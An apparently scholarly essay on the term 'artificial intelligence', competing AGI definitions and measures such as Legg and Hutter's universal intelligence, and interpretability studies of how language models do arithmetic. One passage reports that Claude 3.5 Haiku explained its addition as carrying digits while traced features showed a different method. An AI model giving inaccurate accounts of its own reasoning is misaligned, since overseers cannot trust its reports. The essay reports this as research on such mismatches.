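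People may answer such questions by thinking of a similar phrase. Someone who thought of artificial flowers would say that artificial intelligence is not intelligence, while someone who thought of artificial light would say that it is. In *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025) tested how far this explanation goes. They wrote a program that stored people's ratings for 279 common adjective-noun pairs and used the most similar ones to predict ratings for other pairs. For instance, it might predict that people would call a counterfeit scarf a scarf because they accept counterfeit watches as watches.

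The program did well when it could look up pairs it had stored, but less well on pairs that were probably new to everyone. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, its answers for the new pairs differed from people's by 0.25, compared with 0.17 for the best language model. The researchers also asked people to answer by analogy for 96 pairs, and for several of these the ratings differed significantly from those of the original participants, who had not been told to use analogy. Analogy therefore seems to explain many of the answers but not all, and people probably also work out a phrase's meaning from its parts. If so, someone's idea of intelligence should affect their answer, whichever artificial thing comes to mind first.

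### Whether "artificial" always means second best

"Artificial" does not always mark a lesser substitute for something natural, though a stronger version of the complaint says it does, and President Trump's remark that AI is "not artificial" seems to assume the same. An artificial satellite is not a substitute for the Moon or anything else. Artificial sweeteners are substitutes, but they are much sweeter than what they replace. Artificial selection, in which breeders choose which animals or plants reproduce, can change a species much faster than natural selection usually does.

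More plausibly, the word often sounds unfavourable even when the thing it describes is real. An artificial smile is still a smile, but an insincere one. Research on chatbots and voice assistants provides similar evidence. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) draws on two earlier studies of the adjectives that describe these systems' personalities. In one, by Völkel and colleagues, "artificial" belongs to the same group as "fake", "superficial", "passionless" and "annoying". Every chatbot is man-made, so a user who calls one more artificial than another must mean something else, perhaps that it sounds stilted. "Synthetic" appears in the same group as "artificial" in both studies, which is a reason to doubt that it would be a kinder word.

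However, these adjectives describe how a system seems to people, whereas "artificial" in "artificial intelligence" is part of the name of a whole category. Someone can find a voice assistant artificial in the unflattering sense and still use the category name neutrally. The studies show that people can have the unflattering sense in mind when they think about machines, but not that the name prompts it.

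*From artificial to organic* (2025) objects instead that "artificial" suggests these systems have nothing human in their origins. It argues that they distil knowledge human communities have built up over generations. The objection is odd, given that the word literally means "made by people", but some people may hear it that way, since it also brings to mind factories and chemicals. The word could therefore mislead people about where the machines' abilities come from, even if it does not lead them to think the abilities are fake.

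### Chinese, German and Icelandic

If the word "artificial" makes people think machine intelligence is fake, that idea should be weaker in languages where the equivalent word doesn't suggest fakeness, such as Chinese. The Chinese name for AI is *réngōng zhìnéng*, and *réngōng* consists of the characters for "person" and "work". It also appears in the words for artificial lakes and artificial respiration, and on a customer service line it means a human agent. Chinese has another common word, *jiǎ*, for false things, and people often call artificial flowers *jiǎhuā*, "false flowers". A Chinese speaker can therefore use different words for Sokolowski's artificial flowers and his artificial light.

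German is much more like English. The adjective in *künstliche Intelligenz* has a flattering origin, since it comes from *Kunst*, which means "art" and once meant skill more generally, but its present use is as ambiguous as that of "artificial". Germans use *künstlich* for both artificial light and artificial flowers, and a *künstliches Lächeln* is a forced smile.

The Icelandic word for AI, *gervigreind*, may suggest a fake even more strongly. *Greind* means "intelligence", but the prefix *gervi-* also appears in the words for false teeth and pseudoscience, and the noun *gervi* means a guise or disguise. Yet a *gervitungl*, literally an "artificial moon", is a satellite that really orbits the Earth. Here too, the noun and what people know about the thing can outweigh the prefix.

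Dictionaries can show which associations are available in a language, but not which ones speakers notice. Ross and her colleagues studied only English in 2024, and cautioned that the effects of such adjectives may vary between languages and cultures. Their question would be easy to ask in Chinese and Icelandic. If speakers of both languages also answered "Probably yes", the hesitation would be hard to attribute to the English word "artificial". If Icelanders were much more doubtful than Chinese speakers, the wording would be a plausible cause, but researchers would also need to compare answers about other manufactured things, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

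### Whether anyone still hears the word

Perhaps none of this matters because the name is now so familiar that people use it purely as a label, like "starfish". Simon thought it might be easier "to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it", and expected it to become so idiomatic that nobody would use it for empty rhetoric.

Most people now say "AI", and the abbreviation contains neither word. Ross and her colleagues note in their 2025 paper that people store common phrases in memory as whole units, even when they could work out the meaning from the parts. Someone who has heard "artificial intelligence" thousands of times need not work out its meaning from the two words each time.

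But a stored phrase can keep its associations. People understand "false teeth" without having to work out what it means, and the phrase still sounds unflattering. People also notice the separate words again when someone draws attention to them, as politicians and critics of the name often do. Simon's prediction about rhetoric has not come true so far.

The ratings cannot settle this, because asking people whether artificial intelligence is still intelligence makes them think about the adjective, even if they have not noticed it for years. A better experiment would measure the adjective's effect without asking about it, as psychologists often do with word recognition. Participants read a phrase, then see a string of letters and press a key as soon as they know whether it is a real word. People usually recognise a word faster after reading something related to it. If they recognised "fake"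 or "plastic" faster after "artificial intelligence" than after "machine intelligence", the unflattering sense would still be active. If there were no difference, but "artificial flower" did speed up recognition of those words, Simon's view would look much stronger.

A study should also test "AI" as a third phrase, because the full name might have an effect that the abbreviation has lost. It should include children and people learning English, since any effect of "artificial" should be largest among people who are new to the name.

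## "General" and "human-level" intelligence as measures taken from people

Most definitions of what the field is trying to build refer to people, and dropping the word "artificial" would not change that. In a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, Mark Gubrud gave an early definition of artificial general intelligence as systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Later definitions mostly refer to what people can do rather than to their brains, but they differ on which people and which tasks.

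OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task people can do. Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, grade systems by the share of skilled adults each one matches or outperforms. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as half of them across a wide range of tasks, and an "expert" one at least as well as 90 per cent. The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, allowing for what a system starts with and how much practice it gets. That definition doesn't need to mention people, but Chollet still recommends measuring progress against human intelligence.

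Suppose a program does office work better than most employees but cannot remember the previous day's work. OpenAI might have to call it AGI if office work makes up most of the economy. By Hassabis's description it would fall short, because people can remember what they did the day before. Chollet would ask how quickly it could learn an unfamiliar job. OpenAI's wording also depends on the labour market, so a machine could come closer to AGI without changing if an industry in which people outperformed it shrank.

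This is partly why experts can disagree about whether AGI exists when looking at the same systems. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that some researchers announced that AGI had arrived in 2023, and others did so in *Nature* in 2026. They attribute such announcements to confusion over what the term means.

### Scoring a machine as a well-educated adult

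*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. It requires a machine to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and it sets out how to check this. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on about a century of testing people. Psychologists gave people many different tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability.

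Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests made for people to machines and grouped them under ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The researchers count a total of 100 per cent as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

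The speed tests show how much this scale depends on people. There are ten, worth 1 per cent each, including reading, writing, reaction time and drawing as many circles as possible with a computer mouse in 20 seconds. A machine that writes a hundred times faster than a person earns the same 1 per cent as one that only keeps up, and it can still lose marks for being slow with the mouse. This scoring makes sense for testing whether a machine can match a person at everything, but it would be an odd way to measure how fast a machine is. The scale also gives no credit for abilities that no person has.

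Hendrycks and colleagues justify the choice by calling humans the only existing example of general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares AGI definitions, credits them with building on a long tradition of test construction and saying exactly whom a machine has to match. It separates the psychological theory, which was not designed to judge AI, from the later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests.

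*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the ten scores lets strength in one area make up for a complete absence in another. Multiplying them instead would make the total zero if any one score were zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system with 90 per cent overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

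A harder problem is that the ten abilities may not be the right ones for machines. Psychologists found them by studying how people differ, and machines may not differ in the same ways. In people, for instance, a good memory for stories and the ability to learn a new routine might depend on some of the same parts of the brain, but an engineer can add one to a computer system without the other. The theory may still be a useful checklist, but its success with people doesn't show that it describes the structure of intelligence in general.

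### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was for years Meta's best-known AI researcher, thinks it is a mistake to call human intelligence general. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a February 2025 talk in Paris in which he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and AGI "kind of a misnomer". His group preferred "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, pronounced like the French word for "friend".

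In December 2025 LeCun went further on a podcast, saying there was "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that the phrase really refers to human-level intelligence, and that people only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which he said people play badly because they lack the memory to search many lines of play.

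Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain is general in the sense that a Turing machine is. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step procedure given unlimited time and storage, and Hassabis thinks brains come close to this. He also found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

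A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any chess program's instructions. But Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. A person checking one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to examine that many. Hassabis was describing what a person could work out with unlimited time, and LeCun what a person can do before the game ends. They disagreed less about the facts than about which of these should be called "general".

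LeCun, Goldfeder, Wyder and Shwartz-Ziv answered Hassabis in their 2026 paper. They doubt that brains are roughly Turing machines, but argue that even if brains are, people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. In their view, we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, who is good at chess compared with other people but much worse than an ordinary computer can be.

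Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns, because nobody can test a system on every possible task. Measuring learning speed is an improvement for some purposes, since we can predict little about how a machine will handle a new task from its results on a fixed list.

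But the definition still refers to people. The system has to beat them at everything they can do, and the extra tasks have to be useful, presumably to us. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" undefined. Their objection to the word "general" also matters little for Hendrycks and colleagues, who could call their target "human-breadth intelligence" and keep every test. Goldfeder and colleagues answer such points by arguing that the wording of a field's goal matters, because the belief that humans are general has led researchers to set goals that are too narrow. They give examples of narrow definitions, but no evidence that the word "general" caused them.

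### Legal definitions

Lawmakers have mostly defined AI without comparing it to people. In United States law, section 9401 of title 15 defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The definition mentions humans only as the source of the system's objectives and some of its inputs. It does not require a system to think like a person or as well as one.

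The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted very similar wording in 2019. In 2023 it removed the reference to "human-defined" objectives. The definition now covers any system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, for objectives that may be explicit or implicit. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 follows this definition closely. It also defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, again without mentioning people.

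The United States defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019 is an exception. Its list of what counts as AI includes systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like" perception or cognition and systems designed to "think or act like a human". But the list also includes systems designed to act rationally, so it resembles Russell and Norvig's four-way classification of the field more than a claim that all AI imitates people.

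These texts show that AI can be defined without comparing it to people. But a legal definition only has to determine which products a law covers, so the texts don't provide a way to measure intelligence without that comparison. A program that recommends films can meet the European definition as fully as the most capable language model. The texts also keep some mental vocabulary. Systems "perceive" their environments in the American statute and "infer" in the other two definitions.

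### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the best-known attempt to measure intelligence without reference to people. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that could include a person, a dog, a fly and a computer program. IQ would not work, because it only compares a person with other people, with the average set at 100. After collecting dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, they summed up intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

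They imagine an agent that interacts with an environment in rounds. In each round the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Rewards take the place of instructions, as food does when we train an animal that can't understand what we want. Legg and Hutter then define the agent's universal intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

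- **π** (pi) is the agent.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a maze.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
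- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Σ** (sigma) means that we add up the results, and **Υ** (upsilon) is the total.

Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter consider it intelligent to try simple explanations first. When an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Nobody would call 58 the intelligent answer, even though it fits the four numbers equally well.

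To see how the measure works, suppose there are only two environments, both games with an "up" and a "down" button. In the steady game, pressing "up" earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, while pressing "down" earns nothing. In the alternating game, the agent earns the same amounts for pressing a different button from the previous round, and either button earns the reward in the first round. Say the steady game has a complexity of 2 bits and the alternating game 3 bits, although real descriptions would be much longer. Their weights are then 1/4 and 1/8.

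Three agents can be compared. The repeater always presses "up". The alternator starts with "up" and switches every time. The adapter presses "up" twice. If the second press earned a reward, it keeps pressing "up"; otherwise, it starts switching. In the alternating game it therefore loses only the 1/4 from the second round. The adapter's score is 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 3/4, or about 0.34.

| Agent | Reward in steady game | Reward in alternating game | Score | Score if the weights are swapped |
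|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | 1 | 1/2 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Alternator | 2/3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Adapter | 1 | 3/4 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

With the original weights, the adapter scores highest because it does well in both games. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score because it could only play chess, a complex environment with a tiny weight. A very basic program that records which actions have led to rewards would outscore it. Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric" and don't know how well people would score on it. They suggest that some learning programs might do better than people, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

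Nobody can calculate the score, however, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Joel Veness later tried to approximate the measure, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Other tests based on complexity are more practical. In the C-Test, for example, the subject has to work out which letter comes next in "a, a, z, c, y, e, x". The answer is "g", because two sequences alternate, one running backwards through the alphabet and the other skipping forwards. Researchers have given the C-Test to people with sensible results, but it only tests whether the subject can spot patterns, while universal intelligence also requires acting.

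Almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that, because of the weighting, these barely affect an agent's score. Goldfeder and colleagues object that no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best on average when all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter had already replied that their measure doesn't count them equally. It also doesn't need any real agent to reach the top of the scale.

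### Who decides what is simple

A more serious objection is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the language we write the program in, or technically on the *reference machine* that runs it. The last column of the table uses a different reference machine, which makes the alternating game the simpler one and moves the alternator from last place to first.

Legg and Hutter knew that their measure depends on the choice of reference machine. Changing the machine lengthens a program by at most the length of a translator between the two machines, which is the same for every program. That makes little difference when comparing the complexity of long strings. But each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so a translator of only 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent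 agents, provided the reference machines were simple.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove how much an agent's score can depend on the weights given to different environments. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always the maximum, and the other leads to "hell", where it is always zero. They then choose weights that give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total. An agent that happens to choose heaven scores more than 0.999, and an agent that chooses hell scores less than 0.001, however well or badly it does in other environments.

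Leike and Hutter use the same method on AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the original reference machine but scores close to zero on a suitably chosen one. Any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can score close to the maximum on some machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

They call their own contrived reference machines unnatural, but it is hard to say what would make a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to define naturalness by how short a program each machine needs to simulate the others, and found that the calculation never converges. We could require a short translator to some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard, and researchers would probably choose a language they find simple. The universal intelligence measure therefore leaves out human abilities but still depends on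 human judgement about which problems matter most.

### Tests that favour people

Since nobody can use universal intelligence directly, researchers mostly give machines tests designed for people. Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways this can go wrong, apart from the unequal instructions in the study of nested clauses.

They call one *auxiliary oversight*, which means taking every failure as proof that a model lacks an ability, when something else may have caused it. A student who knows the material can still fail an exam because of nerves. Their example is a study by Hu and Frank of whether language models follow English grammar. One method is to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to answer 1 or 2 for the better sentence. Another is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, without asking it anything. The second method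 gave different, often better, results. Answering the question also requires the ability to judge sentences on request. Small children, similarly, speak grammatically long before they can answer questions about grammar.

The other error is *mechanistic chauvinism*, which means dismissing a machine's success because it used a method that people don't use. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of addition. A program that only looks up sums in a stored table can't really add, since it fails on any sum that isn't there. But a network that has learned a general method can add, however strange the method. Nanda and colleagues found such a method in a small network they had trained on clock arithmetic, in which 10 plus 5 can equal 3. The network turned the numbers into angles and combined them with trigonometry. Hardly anyone adds that way, but the method gave correct answers for sums outside the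 training data.

Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this error when they criticise "capability contortions". They say that AI systems use very long working memories to make up for their lack of long-term memory, and web searches to make up for unreliable recall. It would be mechanistic chauvinism to object only that people remember things differently. But they also argue that long working memories take a lot of computing power and fail on tasks that last days or weeks. Researchers can test this claim about results by giving systems such tasks.

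Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for measuring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. One of his examples is the complaint that neural networks need far too much data. The networks in AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from more than 160,000 games by human experts and then from over 100 million games against versions of themselves. Lee can't have played more than 50,000 games in his life. Critics add that people can learn to recognise and draw a new handwritten character from a single example.

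Buckner answers that human learning involves more examples than common sense supposes. An adult who learns a new character at a glance has been looking at written characters for decades, and at lines and curves since birth. A child who watches a cat cross the room sees it from many angles. We would probably count that as one example, but it could give a network hundreds of pictures. "One example" is therefore the wrong figure for people, though this doesn't show that people and networks need the same amount of data, and the gap for Go looks very large.

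Similarly, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against requiring nearly perfect grammar from a language model before crediting it with human-like knowledge, while ignoring the mistakes people make. Linguists usually put a speaker's slips down to tiredness or distraction. They may be right, but then they need a reason not to look for similar explanations of the model's errors. Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated adult" is also somewhat idealised. They say a score of 100 per cent means mastery of every area they test, not just a college degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short of AGI.

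### The space of possible minds

In his 1984 essay *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman suggested that researchers stop looking for a single line between things that have minds and things that don't, and instead map the many separate ways in which adults, babies, chimpanzees, mice and machines differ. He expected the map to have sharp breaks, because a system can have or lack particular mechanisms, and adding one may suddenly make new things possible. On such a map, "human-level" describes a position among many kinds of minds rather than a point on a single scale.

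Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), who work for the company Evolutionairy AI, propose something similar for current AI in *Machine Psychometrics*. They would give each system a profile of its habits instead of a rank. The profile would record, for instance, whether the system gives in to a user who is confident but wrong, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. We can check the last of these without knowing how people behave. If a system is 70 per cent sure of each of a hundred answers, about seventy of them should be right.

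People are still the right comparison for many purposes, as they were for the hospital that wanted software to read X-rays. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid to do. A court deciding whether a self-driving car was dangerous may reasonably ask what a careful driver would have done. Both comparisons are with particular people doing a particular task, which avoids most of the trouble with "general" intelligence.

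Safety planners also need to compare AI with people, but not always on overall ability. Hendrycks and colleagues define several types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Recursive AI" could carry out all of AI research without human help, and "replacement AI" would do almost every task better and more cheaply than people. It makes sense for both definitions to mention people, because the first concerns a loss of human involvement and the second a loss of human work. But "pandemic AI", which could design and produce a dangerous new virus, would be just as dangerous if it failed the memory tests and scored 60 per cent overall. Planners who waited for human-level AI could therefore miss it.

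There is also a philosophical argument for using people as the measure, similar to Haugeland's suspicion that "intelligence" would mean nothing to us without some human chauvinism. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, argues that all our concepts of intelligence come from living creatures, whose intelligence is ultimately the capacity to survive and breed. He thinks AI researchers have taken a few skills that modern societies value, such as formal reasoning, and built from them an incoherent idea of "mind-in-general".

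If Bruiger is right, we have no reason to call what Legg and Hutter's formula measures "intelligence". Legg and Hutter would answer that they started from ordinary definitions and made them precise, and that a machine with a high score would be extremely capable whatever we called it. Biology may not provide a better starting point, because we can't tell from living examples alone which of their features the word refers to. Legg and Hutter remark that if the test were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

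Millière and Rathkopf allow that research on machine abilities presumably has to begin with human ones. They would use human abilities to decide what to look for, without requiring every other case to match them. Astronomers were in a similar position before the 1990s, when the only planets they knew around a Sun-like star were our own. They expected giant planets to orbit far from their stars, as Jupiter does. When they found giants that circle their stars in a few days, they still called them planets and changed their ideas about where planets can be.

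## How far current systems are copies of human thinking

Developers train language models to imitate human writing. A defender of the name "artificial intelligence" could therefore agree with critics that it suggests a copy of people, and reply that this describes the machines accurately. Whether this reply works depends on whether training copies human thinking or only the writing it produces. A student who copies out a proof may do none of the thinking that led the mathematician to discover it.

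### Learning from text

In the first stage of training, a number called the loss measures how badly the model predicts the tokens of a text:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t from 1 to N

- **N** is the number of tokens in the text.
- **xₜ** is the token that really comes at position t.
- **p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)** is the probability that the model gave to that token, given all the earlier ones.
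- **ln** is the natural logarithm, which is zero for a probability of 1 and negative for anything smaller. The minus sign makes the loss positive.

The loss at a position is 0 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.61 if it was 0.01.

Suppose the training text contains a hundred sentences that begin "She put the kettle on and made some". Seventy continue with "tea" and thirty with "coffee", and the model assigns probability only to those two words.

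| Model's probability for "tea" | Loss when the text has "tea" | Loss when the text has "coffee" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |

The average is lowest when the model's probability for "tea" is exactly 0.7. A model that gave "tea" a higher probability would do worse, even though "tea" is always the best single guess. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards people's habits, including bad ones. If a third of writers misspell a word, the ideal model gives the misspelling a probability of a third. Because the text comes from millions of people, the same model learns to continue a physics paper, a quarrel or a villain's speech.

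This is imitation in a strict sense, but only of the writing, because the formula includes nothing about how the writer arrived at the next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. In a list of scientific references, the model had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The person who typed the reference presumably copied the year from the article. The model reached 1995 partly by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began.

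Copying how people think might be the easiest way to predict what they write. Training would then produce human-like methods even if nobody intended it. We can't tell from the loss whether this has happened, because any two methods that give the same probabilities have the same loss.

### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards any attempt that reaches a correct answer, so a solution no person would have thought of gets the same reward as a familiar one.

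Training that rewards correct answers can make a model favour methods that people rarely use. For example, a model might use a schoolbook method in 90 per cent of its attempts and get 60 per cent of those right, and use an odd method in the other 10 per cent and get 90 per cent of those right. Its overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 63 per cent. Many training procedures compare each attempt with the average for the same problem. The odd method does 27 points better than that average and the schoolbook method 3 points worse, so the odd method becomes more common. Training to predict the next word would have kept it rare if people seldom write that way. AlphaGo likewise learned first from human games and then from games against itself.

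Reinforcement learning departs from imitation less than this suggests, because it can reward only what the model already does at least occasionally, and the model's first attempts come from patterns it learned from text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) cites a finding by Venhoff and colleagues that models without this training often contain many of the same mechanisms as models with it. On their account, reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to use those mechanisms more productively.

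Dalton's own experiment fits that account fairly well. It compared three successive versions of the open model Olmo-3 on sums with two, four or six digits. The first version was trained on worked examples, the second also on preferences between answers, and the third also with reinforcement learning. When each version received written steps from the others, all three gave more correct answers with the last version's steps. But Dalton could read the carried digits from the internal activity of the first and last versions about equally well. Reinforcement learning seems to have improved the written working more than the arithmetic underneath. On six-digit sums, though, the last version often kept writing and never finished.

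The steps a model writes out are also weak evidence that it reasons like a person. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* describes an experiment in which examples made of random tokens helped models as much as examples of step-by-step reasoning did. It also describes a method by Hao and colleagues that feeds the model's internal state back in instead of the next written token. People can think without words too, but these results mean that a sentence such as "first I add the ones" need not describe what the model is doing.

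### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to see how it adds two-digit numbers. Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to reproduce much of the model's activity using 30 million simpler units, called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "this number ends in 9". They could then trace which features activated which others on the way to an answer.

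Researchers found that Claude used two main paths at the same time to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path used only the last digits, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to one for "the sum ends in 5". Neither path alone gave the answer, but together they led to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, and Claude wrote 95.

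The link from "6 and 9" to "5" works like an entry in a table, and Lindsey and colleagues point out that many people have memorised the same table. The rest of Claude's method differs from the one schools teach. A pupil adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, and carries the 1, which is needed to get the tens right. Claude's rough path gives a sum near 95 without first adding the last digits.

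Tracing features only suggests an explanation, so the team tested it by changing the features directly. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 should have given 92, so the pattern isn't perfect. The same features were also active in the *Polymer* reference. When the researchers replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" there, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

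They then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when the researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same rough-size and last-digit features. They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever weight adjustments improved its predictions. Claude therefore copied how people explain addition without copying how they do it.

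This is strong evidence about one model and one kind of sum, but the second network reproduces Claude's activity only approximately, and the researchers say their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also compared Claude with the standard written method. Adults doing sums in their heads often estimate, or round 59 up to 60 and take 1 away, so Claude's method may be closer to human mental arithmetic than to the written method.

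The result also concerns answers given immediately. A model that adds in an alien way when it answers at once can apparently still rely partly on the human schoolbook method when it writes out its working. Dalton stopped later steps of Olmo-3's calculations from drawing on particular earlier statements. After reinforcement learning, blocking statements about carrying changed the model's later predictions more than blocking randomly chosen statements did.

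### Other models, other sums

Later work has found similar parallel shortcuts in other models. *ADAG* (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answers all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 18 + 24, one group of neurons responded to sums near 42 and another to even sums.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) put questions such as "What month is six months after August?" to the same family of model. The model turned August into 8, added 6 to get 14, and converted 14 into February. Researchers already knew that it represents the months as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so it could have moved six steps around the circle instead. The same 28 neurons did the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from the August question into an unrelated sum,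 the model tended to answer 14.

A person who numbers the months might follow the same plan. But the model does the addition in the middle using several circles at once, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. On the circle for 5, the number 14 sits in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but on the circle for 20 all four sit in different places. Most of these circles fit our decimal system, which the model must have picked up from human text, but it developed this way of adding itself.

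A language model's mistakes can also have an unfamiliar cause. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how a small model, Qwen3-4B, adds three ten-digit numbers. In a shorter sum, 123 + 392 + 136, the ones digits add up to 11 and the tens digits to 14. A pupil carries 1 from the ones to the tens, gets 15, and carries 1 to the hundreds. According to the paper, the model instead estimates a continuous quantity, here 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and rounds it down to 1 to get the carry. If the quantity were 1.98, a slight overestimate could push it past 2 and make the hundreds digit one too high. This account predicts that errors cluster near such thresholds, and they did. People also make off-by-one errors, but usually because they forget to carry.

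Some evidence suggests that models use methods similar to people's. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) studied networks trained to add five-digit numbers and found that they split the task into operations on pairs of digits and used different parts of the network for different operations, which is closer to the method taught in school. But the researchers took their list of operations from human practice, so they were more likely to notice a resemblance than an unfamiliar method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds that the same model may use both rough shortcuts and exact calculation.

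Dalton's results are a reason not to read too much into any of these findings. Olmo-3's internal activity contained information about carried digits, but changing that activity rarely changed the answer as predicted. In 64 test cases on the final version of the model, one method produced the predicted answer 12.5 per cent of the time and the other never did. Dalton may have changed the wrong places, or the model may not use carries in the form Dalton assumed. For similar reasons, Dalton calls the 2025 Claude results suggestive but not definitive evidence that language models run a conventional algorithm.

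Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this mixture of mechanisms is typical of language models. They compare a model to a jury that has no foreman and a new panel each day. Each panel reads the earlier notes and adds some good reasoning and some bad, and on the last day the jury has to deliver a single verdict. With people, we can usually infer one skill from another. For example, someone who explains addition well can probably add. Queloz and Beckmann think this inference is risky for a model, because separate mechanisms may produce the explanation and the sum.

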